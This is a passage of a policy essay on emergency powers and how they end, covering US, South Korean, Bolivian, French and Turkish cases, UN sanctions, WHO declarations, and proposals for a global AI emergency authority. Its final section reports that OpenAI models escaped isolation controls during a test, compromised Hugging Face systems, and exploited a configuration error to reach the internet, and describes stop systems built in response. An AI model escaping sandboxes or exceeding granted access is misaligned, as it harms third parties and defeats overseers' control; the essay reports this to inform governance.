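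Nine days later, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's use of a 1977 emergency powers act to impose tariffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem* (2026). The ruling left the declared emergencies in place. Trump then turned to a 1974 trade act that allows tariffs of up to 15%, which expire after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, an emergency continues if Congress does not act.

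The Office of Representative Roy's *Article One Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, would apply the stricter approach to emergencies by letting a president renew one only if Congress approved the renewal before the emergency lapsed. The president would then need the support of a majority in each house instead of a third of one house. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because the approval would be an ordinary law that the president signs.

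### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's constitution gives its legislature the power that the US Congress lost. Under Article 77, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it, and cannot veto the demand.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and harbouring "anti-state forces". The martial law commander then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police and soldiers tried to keep members out of the building, but some climbed the fence, and staff piled furniture against the doors to block the soldiers. Ending martial law required the votes of 151 of the 300 members. Shortly after 1 a.m. the 190 who had got in voted unanimously to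 end it, and at about 4.30 a.m. Yoon agreed to lift it.

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed four days later, when most of his party boycotted the vote. A second attempt succeeded on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than necessary. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the election that June. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

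The low threshold mattered because 190 votes would have been ten too few if the constitution had required two-thirds of all members to end martial law. The rule also worked because the opposition had a majority, many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and members reached the chamber in time. A slightly faster or more ruthless operation might have prevented the vote. The Assembly later amended the martial law act to forbid anyone to obstruct members from entering, and to bar soldiers and police from the building without the Speaker's permission. A drafter could also let members meet elsewhere or vote remotely if troops block the building.

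### Bolivia weakens its rules

Bolivia rewrote its rules on ending emergencies during a political crisis. Cuts to fuel subsidies and a new land law led to mass protests from May 2026, and roadblocks cut off whole regions. On 26 May, the Asamblea Legislativa Plurinacional's *Ley N° 1732* (2026) repealed the existing emergency statute. Its replacement, Law 1740, was enacted on 8 June, and President Rodrigo Paz declared a state of emergency under it on 20 June.

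The Asamblea Legislativa Plurinacional's *Ley de Regulación de Estados de Excepción* (Law 1740, 2026) changed much more than the time limit in the old statute, its *Ley de Estados de Excepción* (Law 1341, 2020).

| | Law 1341 (2020) | Law 1740 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum first period | 60 days | 90 days |
| Extension | None; a new emergency needed the Assembly's prior permission | Allowed with the Assembly's permission, with no stated maximum |
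| Majority for approval | All members | Members present |
| If the Assembly misses its 72-hour deadline | No rule keeping the measures alive | The measures continue until it decides |
| Early termination | By the Assembly, at any time | By presidential decree |
| Reports | Weekly, and a final one within 48 hours | A final one within 30 working days |

The old law required 84 votes in the 166-member Assembly to approve an emergency, but under Law 1740, 51 are enough if only 100 members attend. The rule on missed deadlines is worse, because a president whose allies can delay a vote no longer needs to win it. Law 1740 also presumes that police and soldiers acted legally during an emergency, whereas the old law voided any measure that exempted officials from responsibility.

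In *Zu viel Militär, zu wenig Kontrolle*, an article on a German international law blog, Fritze (2026) argues that the reform weakens parliamentary control, loosens the limits on using the military and protects the security forces rather than citizens. In her view this conflicts with the American Convention on Human Rights, although she doesn't consider the increase to 90 days unlawful in itself. But the longer period means the government needs to go to the Assembly twice instead of three times to keep an emergency in force for 180 days.

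Defenders of the emergency can point to its broad support. Bolivia's derogation notice (United Nations, *Notification under Article 4 (3)*, 2026) records that more than two-thirds of the Assembly backed it in June, which would easily have been enough under the old rules. The government also sent the notice within two days, even though Law 1740 dropped the old law's express duty to notify the UN within 24 hours.

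By September the case for the emergency had changed. Paz had declared it to clear roads that protesters were already blocking. When the Assembly extended it by 90 days on 17 September, new protests against the government's economic policies had been announced, according to ABC Color's *Parlamento de Bolivia aprueba ampliación del estado de excepción* (2026). A reviewer should ask why ordinary policing couldn't handle protests that hadn't yet begun. Members were also unsure of the voting rules. Erbol's *Ampliación del estado de excepción genera dudas y rechazo en la Asamblea* (2026) quotes a deputy who thought an extension needed a two-thirds vote, although Law 1740 requires only a majority of those present.

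The Assembly may yet let the emergency lapse in mid-December. *Lara y bancadas acuerdan no apoyar ampliación del estado de excepción* (Erbol, 2026) reports that Vice President Edmand Lara announced on 1 December that the party blocs had agreed not to support another extension, although the defence minister wanted one. The blocs opposed it because Bolivia's constitution forbids starting a constitutional reform during a state of emergency, and this was holding up a reform to attract investment. The ban was meant to restrain rulers, but it has also given legislators their own reason to want the emergency to end.

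### Asking a court to end it

Courts are more willing to strike down a particular measure than to declare that an emergency is over. In January 2016, two months after the Paris terrorist attacks, a French human rights group asked the country's highest administrative court to suspend the state of emergency. The judge refused, finding that the danger continued.

Israel's state of emergency dates from May 1948, and its parliament renews it each year. A civil rights organisation challenged it in 1999. The Supreme Court kept the case open until 2012, pressing the government to reform laws that applied only during an emergency, and then dismissed it. Some of those laws regulated ordinary matters, so ending the emergency would have left gaps. Drafters should avoid making ordinary laws depend on an emergency, because this gives even a well-meaning parliament a reason to keep renewing it.

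### Emergency measures made permanent

A government can end an emergency on time and keep many of the emergency powers by moving them into ordinary law. France's parliament extended the state of emergency of November 2015 six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, two days after France enacted a terrorism law to replace it. Wallace lists several emergency powers that the law carried over, including closing places of worship, confining people to a particular area and creating security zones where police could search people. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, said this created a "de facto state of qualified emergency" in ordinary law.

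The French government could argue that the new versions of the powers were milder. Police now needed a judge's permission to search a home, and the authorities could no longer confine someone to an area smaller than a municipality. They could use the powers only against terrorism, whereas during the emergency they had used some of them against environmental protesters. But parliament had to choose between the new law and a longer emergency, which made the law look moderate. Under a sunset clause, the main powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament postponed that date and then made the powers permanent in July 2021.

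Türkiye's emergency ended in July 2018, and within a week parliament passed Law No. 7145. For three years, the law let the authorities dismiss public officials over alleged links to terrorist groups and hold some suspects for up to twelve days without charge. In 2021 parliament extended several of these powers for another year. The law also let provincial governors restrict people's movements for up to fifteen days. Wallace cites the legal scholar Başak Çalı, who observed that during the pandemic Türkiye could use such governors' powers without derogating or changing the law much.

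Such laws change what people regard as normal, so the next crisis seems to require harsher ones. Wallace illustrates this with Britain's limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge. The seven-day limit that Britain had defended as an emergency measure for Northern Ireland became ordinary law for the whole country in 2000, though now with a judge's approval. Parliament doubled it to 14 days in 2003. The government then asked for 90 days, and in 2006 Parliament allowed 28.

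The 28-day limit also shows that a sunset clause can work. The limit had to be renewed every year, so in 2011 a new government could end it by letting it lapse, without passing a law to repeal it. The limit then returned to fourteen days, which was still twice the old emergency limit.

A drafter can make it harder for emergency powers to become permanent by barring parliament from copying them into ordinary law during an emergency and for six months afterwards. The government would then have to manage without those powers once the emergency ended, which would provide some evidence of whether it needed them. But the government might prolong the emergency instead, so the ban would work only alongside strict limits on renewal.

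## When an international organisation holds emergency power

International organisations also gain powers in a crisis and sometimes keep them afterwards. The derogation rules do little to restrain an organisation such as the UN, because it isn't a party to the human rights treaties.

An international organisation also has no electorate. Governments choose its leaders, so a reviewer can't look for a postponed election or jailed opposition members as signs of abuse. Leaders entrenching themselves is less of a danger, since the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), for example, can serve only two five-year terms. The greater danger is that the organisation keeps a power it took for one crisis, or that its strongest members use the organisation to impose their policies on everyone else.

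### Who answers for the organisation's orders

Organisations usually act through states, which remain bound by their own treaties. Those treaties protect people only if a court will hold the state responsible. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the Strasbourg Court refused to examine a complaint from a man whom NATO-led troops in Kosovo had held for months on their commander's orders. The Security Council had authorised the mission, so the Court treated the detention as the UN's act and decided that it had no jurisdiction over the UN.

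The Court was stricter in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012). Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies, lived in an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. A Security Council committee put him on its list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and Switzerland then barred him from crossing its territory. He couldn't leave the enclave for almost six years, although Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 for lack of evidence. The Court held that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the UN sanctions and had violated Nada's right to private and family life.

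A state has less freedom when the organisation's order is precise. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other treaties, so a government can argue that it had no choice but to comply.

### How organisations gain authority in a crisis

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) calls these sudden gains "authority leaps" and contrasts them with mission creep, in which officials extend their work so slowly that governments barely notice. In an authority leap, the organisation openly does something that its rules don't clearly allow, and justifies it by the crisis. It takes over another body's function and overrides the rights of states or individuals.

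An international organisation has no police force, so it depends on states to obey its decisions. Kreuder-Sonnen therefore expects authority leaps only where the most powerful members at least tolerate them, and expects weaker states to bear most of the harm. Powerful states may start such a leap through a council they control, or the organisation's officials may start it on their own. During the euro crisis, Germany and other lenders relied on officials of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund to impose spending cuts on Greece.

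Few international organisations have rules for declaring or ending an emergency, so their leaders have a reason to deny that they are doing anything exceptional.

Some of these powers become permanent, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet, and others shrink again, which he calls a rollback. He explains the difference in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*. Those who gained from the power try to keep it, those who lost by it try to remove it, and the result depends on which side convinces other governments and the public. Both sides argue about proportionality:

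- **Necessity.** Arguments for keeping a power are more convincing while people still regard the crisis as serious.
- **Effectiveness.** They are also more convincing if the measures visibly worked.
- **Cost.** Arguments for removing it are more convincing if the measures violate widely accepted rights of individuals.

According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the United States and most other permanent members of the Security Council wanted to keep both of the powers the Council took after 11 September 2001, but had to accept limits on one of them. This counts against the alternative explanation that powerful states keep whatever powers they want.

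### Laws for every country

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council order binding measures against a threat to peace. Before 2001, governments generally understood this as a power to deal with particular conflicts.

On 28 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373 without a public debate. Colombia was then a member, and its deputy ambassador later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The resolution ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls, and it set no end date. Parts of it came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had ratified, so the Council was imposing rules that states had been free to decline.

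The United States wrote most of the resolution and had to change almost nothing at home. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new duties against domestic opponents. An order from an international body can therefore help a national ruler abuse power, and the ruler can blame the body for the abuse.

The Council legislated in the same way in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and again in 2014 on foreign fighters. Some states, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, objected in 2004 that the Charter gave the Council no such power. The Council adopted the resolution despite their objections, and hardly any government objected in 2014.

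Arguments may not have been the only reason the objections faded. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), Monika Heupel points to how the Council implemented Resolution 1540. It worked with established arms control bodies and copied the reporting procedures of other UN institutions. It never punished states that deliberately ignored the resolution, so governments had little reason to fight it. Heupel also warns against exaggerating the change, because the Council had legislated on only three subjects in twenty years.

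### The terrorist sanctions list

The UN Security Council's list of terrorism suspects began in 1999 with sanctions against the Taliban, and the Council later extended it to al-Qaeda and its associates anywhere in the world. A state proposed a name, and a committee of all fifteen Council members added it if none of them objected. Every country then had to freeze the person's assets and stop them from travelling. The people on the list had no hearing, didn't see the evidence and couldn't appeal to a court.

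Removing a name also needed the consent of all fifteen members. Belgium had proposed listing Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a couple who worked for a Muslim charity. A Belgian court dismissed the criminal case against them in 2005, and Belgium asked the sanctions committee to remove them, but other members refused. In 2008 the Human Rights Committee ruled against Belgium for proposing their names too early, but it had no power over the sanctions committee, which kept them on the list until 2009.

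The most important challenge came from Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list since October 2001. The European Union had frozen his assets under its own regulation, so he sued in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. The judges said they were reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, but a state can't easily obey the Security Council if its own courts keep annulling the measures that implement those resolutions.

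The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations and put him back on the EU's list. A lower EU court annulled that decision too, and in 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It required the EU to have evidence for at least one of its reasons for listing someone. The UN sanctions committee had already removed Kadi from its own list in October 2012, after eleven years.

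In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after sixty days unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name. Disagreement among members, which had previously kept people on the list, now leads to their removal if the Ombudsperson has recommended it.

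The Ombudsperson's office had completed 108 cases by September 2024 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). The procedure still leads to removals, including one in February 2025 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

The Ombudsperson is weaker than a court. A committee member who disagrees with a recommendation can refer it to the full Council, where permanent members have a veto. The office also covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so people under the Council's other sanctions can't use it. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, who held the post from 2018, resigned in 2021 over its lack of institutional independence. The office's mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, a summary of the latest extension.

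The rollback gave people a way off the list, but the sanctions have continued. The committee revised 21 entries in August 2026, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026).

### The reverse veto

The Security Council needs nine votes and no veto to adopt or end a resolution. If a measure has no end date, one permanent member can therefore keep it in force even when the other fourteen members want to end it. The law professor David Caron called this the "reverse veto" (Galbraith, 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). The American president can similarly veto a resolution ending an emergency, but Congress can override that veto, whereas nobody can override a permanent member's.

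The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait. The sanctions severely harmed civilians, and several governments came to favour easing them, but the reverse veto let the United States prevent this. The main trade sanctions ended only in May 2003, after the American invasion.

Partly because of Iraq, the Council began putting sunset clauses in its sanctions. The sanctions on Liberia in 2001, for example, lasted one year unless the Council renewed them. But a sunset clause lets one permanent member end a measure that the other fourteen members want to keep. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. Russia can't end the sanctions themselves alone, because they have no end date.

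The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the reverse veto deliberately. Resolution 2231 lifted earlier sanctions, but any state in the agreement could complain that another wasn't keeping its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned the following month, although Russia and China disputed the move's legal validity.

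Galbraith uses the term "trigger termination" for a clause like this, which lets someone other than the Council end part of a resolution. The drafter has to decide who may use it, what they must believe or prove, and how soon the termination takes effect. Caron had proposed letting a large majority of the Council end a measure, with no member able to veto the decision. Galbraith would like the Council to use trigger terminations more often, but thinks one state's complaint should usually not be enough to set one off.

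Caron's version seems the best protection against a measure that only one power still wants, but it is hard to get that power to agree to it beforehand. An AI emergency authority whose strongest members had vetoes would face the same problem.

### SARS and the WHO's new powers

In 2003 the WHO took emergency action that no powerful state had requested. At the time, its International Health Regulations covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and it needed the affected government's approval to publish information about an outbreak.

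SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from unofficial sources. Under its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, the WHO publicly criticised China for withholding information. In April 2003 it began advising travellers to avoid the worst-affected places, including Hong Kong and Toronto. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, note that the WHO had no mandate to issue such warnings. The affected governments protested, but they also tried to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings.

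The 2003 SARS outbreak ended within months, after 774 deaths, and most governments considered the WHO's response a success. Negotiations over new International Health Regulations had made little progress since the 1990s, but in 2005 the member states adopted a revision that gave the WHO legal authority to do much of what it had done during the outbreak.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

The regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The procedure has six steps:

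1. A government assesses a suspicious event within 48 hours. If it could be such an emergency, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them.
2. The WHO's director-general consults the affected government and convenes an Emergency Committee. The director-general picks its members from a roster of experts, and should include at least one whom the affected country nominated.
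3. The affected government may present its views to the committee, which then advises on whether the event qualifies and what countries should do.
4. The director-general decides, taking into account the committee's advice, the government's information and the scientific evidence.
5. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or sharing samples.
6. The recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, by up to three months at a time. They may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly, the meeting of all member states, after the declaration.

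The committee's advice doesn't bind the director-general. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen would have one body decide whether an emergency exists and another choose the measures, whereas in the WHO one official does both.

The time limits are also weaker than they look. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, and it was still in force in 2025 because successive directors-general repeatedly extended the recommendations after finding that the emergency continued. This resembles the routine renewal of national emergencies, although polio recommendations restrict people much less than detention without trial does.

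Even after declaring an emergency, the WHO has no power to close a border, order a lockdown or require vaccination, and its recommendations are not binding. States are legally required to report outbreaks, but the WHO can't punish a government that fails to. A government that restricts travel or trade more than the WHO recommends must explain its health reasons. When the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, it advised against travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway.

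Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014) describes this as a rule-based system because the regulations set out a procedure and criteria in advance. But it notes that the criteria are worded so softly that the director-general can largely decide how much weight to give them.

### The 2009 influenza declaration

The WHO first used the new procedure on 25 April 2009, for a strain of swine flu that had appeared in Mexico. It kept secret the names of all Emergency Committee members except the chair, to protect them from outside pressure.

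The WHO had a separate scale for influenza, with "pandemic" as its highest level. The WHO's website had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The organisation removed those words in early May without public discussion and declared a pandemic on 11 June. The outbreak turned out to be fairly mild.

Twenty-two European governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that depended on a pandemic declaration, and Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that the WHO's declaration directly activated eleven of them. Those governments had to buy large stocks of vaccine that they never used. The regulations don't mention this effect, but a non-binding declaration can have binding consequences if governments have written it into their laws or contracts.

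When the WHO published the names of the committee's members in August 2010, many turned out to have ties to drug companies that had profited from the declaration. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO's secrecy. A review committee that the WHO had appointed also criticised the secrecy, as well as the handling of conflicts of interest, but found no direct evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions. The WHO now names its committee members from the start.

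Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen see the episode as an "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers makes an organisation more inclined to find new emergencies. Later events give the idea little support. The WHO didn't declare another emergency for five years, and critics said its 2014 declaration over Ebola came too late. The criticism over influenza may have made officials more cautious.

### The amendments of 2025

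After COVID-19, governments amended the regulations again. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025 and added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one if a communicable disease meets all of these conditions:

- It has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
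- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action.

The amendments also created a committee of states to help put the regulations into practice. They didn't make the recommendations binding.

An amendment applies to every party that doesn't reject it in time. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, when it was already leaving the WHO. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the wording was vague and that the changes threatened American control over health policy. Italy and Israel also announced that they were rejecting the amendments, and some other governments objected provisionally while their parliaments considered the text. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier change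 to the timetable, so they had until March 2026 to decide.

The American objection is wrong if it means that the WHO could order a lockdown. The separate Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, also expressly says that it gives the WHO no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. The objection is stronger as a complaint about indirect pressure, since the 2009 vaccine contracts showed how much a WHO declaration can cost governments.

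### How well the explanation fits

Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation fits all four powers reasonably well:

| Power | Circumstances that affected the argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council legislation | Fear of terrorism remained high, and the cost fell on states' freedom to decide for themselves | Kept |
| Terrorist sanctions list | Fear had faded by 2006–12, and named people had lost basic rights | Kept, with limits and a review procedure |
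| WHO response to SARS | The outbreak ended quickly, and few states bore any cost | Made lawful in 2005 |
| WHO response to influenza | The disease was mild, and governments paid for unused vaccines | More openness, but the power to declare remained |

One weakness of this explanation is that it is easier to say which arguments were convincing after learning which side won. A proper test would have to measure public fear and the perceived costs before the outcome was known. The evidence is also limited, because E-International Relations mentions only two further cases each for the WHO and the European Union in Kreuder-Sonnen's book, and the two WHO cases are the ones discussed here.

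Court rulings may explain the rollback in the sanctions case better than persuasion does. European governments had to obey both the Security Council and the EU's judges, and after the *Kadi* judgments they couldn't easily do both. Kreuder-Sonnen counts the judges among the opponents who made the case for rollback, but a judgment annulling a measure takes legal effect even if it convinces nobody. Resolution 1373 was harder to challenge this way because it required states to pass laws and named no individuals. A detainee could challenge the resulting national law, but the national government would then take the blame.

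A reviewer should therefore worry most about powers whose harm is spread thinly over many countries. Kadi had a strong reason to spend years litigating and a court that could help him, but a state that has lost some of its freedom to make its own laws may have neither.

### The proposed Emergency Platform

In March 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", crises that affect many countries and several parts of life at once. His examples included pandemics, major climate disasters, the release of a dangerous biological agent, cyberattacks and events in outer space. He also wanted it to cover unforeseen shocks.

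The General Assembly would have given the secretary-general standing authority to convene a platform of governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and experts whenever a sufficiently serious shock occurred, without creating a new permanent body. The secretary-general would have consulted governments and the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council first, but wouldn't have needed a vote. Participants would have made commitments and been accountable for carrying them out. Each platform would have lasted for a limited period, which the secretary-general could extend.

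Governments objected to giving a single official standing authority to decide that there was a global crisis. They also worried about national sovereignty, the vague definition of a shock and overlap with bodies such as the WHO and the Security Council. The proposal included no power to give orders, so the risk of direct abuse was small. But the same person would have started a platform, run it and decided whether to extend it. The experience of 2009 suggests that someone else needs to check such decisions even when the official has no coercive power.

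The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, kept the idea of complex global shocks but not the standing authority to convene a response. It recognises the secretary-general's role in bringing governments together in a crisis, and asks the secretary-general to consider how to strengthen the UN's response within existing authorities and in consultation with member states.

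### Whether these bodies are too weak or too slow

Many people worry instead that international bodies do too little in an emergency. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa is the usual example. The WHO knew of the outbreak in March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The final toll was over 11,000. E-International Relations contrasts this "fiasco" with the response to SARS, when the WHO exceeded its powers and may have saved many lives by doing so.

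COVID-19 showed that declaring an emergency faster isn't enough. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, but that many governments then wasted most of February 2020 waiting to see what would happen. The Security Council didn't call for a worldwide ceasefire until July 2020, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether the resolution should mention the WHO. Heupel and colleagues note that the first months of the pandemic weakened international cooperation, so a crisis doesn't always increase an organisation's authority.

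An international organisation can be too weak to restrain powerful states and still be dangerous to individuals. The Security Council often can't act against a permanent member or its allies, but it could freeze Kadi's assets for eleven years without a hearing. Giving the Council more power wouldn't necessarily make it act where it now fails, because the vetoes would remain. It might only make the Council more dangerous to people whom no powerful state protects.

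The WHO's record suggests that speed matters most when an organisation is sharing information. Its SARS warnings were useful, even though it had no power to compel anyone, because they came early and didn't need China's consent. An organisation can correct a mistaken warning fairly quickly, although places that depend on travel and trade may already have suffered. Freezing someone's assets or closing a country's trade does more lasting harm, so the case for requiring a second body's approval first is much stronger.

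## What a global AI emergency authority could do, and how it could be misused

No international body can declare an AI emergency or order anyone to stop training or using an AI system. As of December 2026, the UN has a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July, but neither can give orders. In September, world leaders at the UN called on governments to pace and coordinate AI development. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, but added that practical solutions were needed. In November, lawyers were still making proposals. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop the most advanced models.

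The United States hasn't settled its own emergency arrangements either. Forkast reported in August that the Kill Switch Act was still before Congress. In the autumn, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to advise on AI policy. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the force has 120 days to deliver a report, which will reportedly cover how the government should respond to AI incidents.

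### Who would decide, and on what evidence

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules are close to impossible while the United States and China are competing. A crisis could suddenly change that, it argues, so governments should prepare for one now. It recommends draft treaties that states could adopt quickly, and "red lines" whose breach would activate agreed procedures. Experts from national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would form rapid-response teams.

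In this plan, national governments keep the emergency powers. These powers would take effect automatically when conditions written in advance are met. A government could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, within limits set by the courts.

An automatic trigger reduces a ruler's discretion, but someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met. If the trigger is an AI system causing a major blackout, for example, officials must first establish that the AI caused it. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves attribute part of the failure to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic to disputes over the virus's origin.

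They also observe that a crisis weakens vetoes. This makes good rules easier to pass, but also bad ones, as the Security Council's counter-terrorism resolution of September 2001 showed. Drafting a treaty in calmer times helps only if the draft limits the powers it grants.

An older proposal would have made states practise for an emergency. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Each state would have to show in regular tests that it could stop a training run at the limit or withdraw public access to a dangerous model. States would also report suspected violations to the Security Council and negotiate to create an agency to enforce the treaty.

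The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American group expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the decisions, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval above 10²², and restrict research into better AI methods. It is a standing ban that could last for decades, rather than an emergency power, but it includes the measures an emergency authority would want.

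Both drafts rely on computing power because inspectors can measure it. But computing power is a poor proxy for danger, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Their limit is about a quarter of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Evidence of how a model behaves would be more relevant, but the developer usually has most of it.

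In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Four days later, Chesterman and Hall (2026) replied in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that Altman had left out the UN. They proposed an international AI agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and let governments share information about serious risks. The agency wouldn't license every model, and they don't list halting a model among its tasks.

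Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition of willing states start the agency without waiting for the United States or China. This avoids a veto, but those two countries are far ahead in AI, so the agency would depend on whatever information their companies chose to share.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Main evidence | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | National governments | Red lines and triggers agreed in advance | Temporary restrictions on AI operations |
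| Miotti (2023) | States, and later an agency | Computing power used in training | Halting training or withdrawing a model |
| Scher and colleagues | A council led by the United States and China | Computing power, chip locations, interviews and intelligence | Bans, sanctions and disruption of forbidden projects |
| Altman's forum | A US-led group | Advice from technical experts | Coordination |
| Chesterman and Hall | An independent agency open to all regions | Shared tests and incident reports | Publishing evidence and standards |

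### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What the authority would do | Who would suffer from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Announce a danger and recommend a response | The developer it names, and that developer's customers |
| Demanding information | Require test results and incident reports | The developer, if its secrets leak |
| Inspection | Enter data centres and interview researchers | The developer and the country it works in |
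| Halting training or use | Order a developer to stop | The developer; for a halt on use, everyone who relies on the model |
| Cutting off computing power | Block chip exports or disconnect data centres | Everyone who uses the chips, including hospitals and universities |

This ranking is only approximate. A warning is formally the mildest power, but it would work like a binding order if countries' own laws made it a trigger for contingency powers, much as European vaccine contracts gave force to the World Health Organization's influenza declaration in 2009.

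Halting the use of AI models can also be more harmful than cutting off new chips. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if the main AI providers failed simultaneously, banking, healthcare and food distribution could collapse. An order to switch off those providers' models would have much the same effect. A halt on training mostly delays models that don't exist yet, so an authority could correct a mistake with less harm done.

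### What a stop order involves

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
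|---|---|
| July | Running its most advanced models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
| By 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access |

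The first two entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The third comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI has since built a central stop system for its research work. Its *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself fails.

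Restarting takes much longer than halting. The September pause lasted eleven days. After the July incident, staff reviewed the halted jobs one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume, and many were still waiting in mid-August. An authority that could order a halt would therefore get most of its power from deciding who may restart and when, because a developer loses more by waiting six months for clearance than by stopping for an afternoon.

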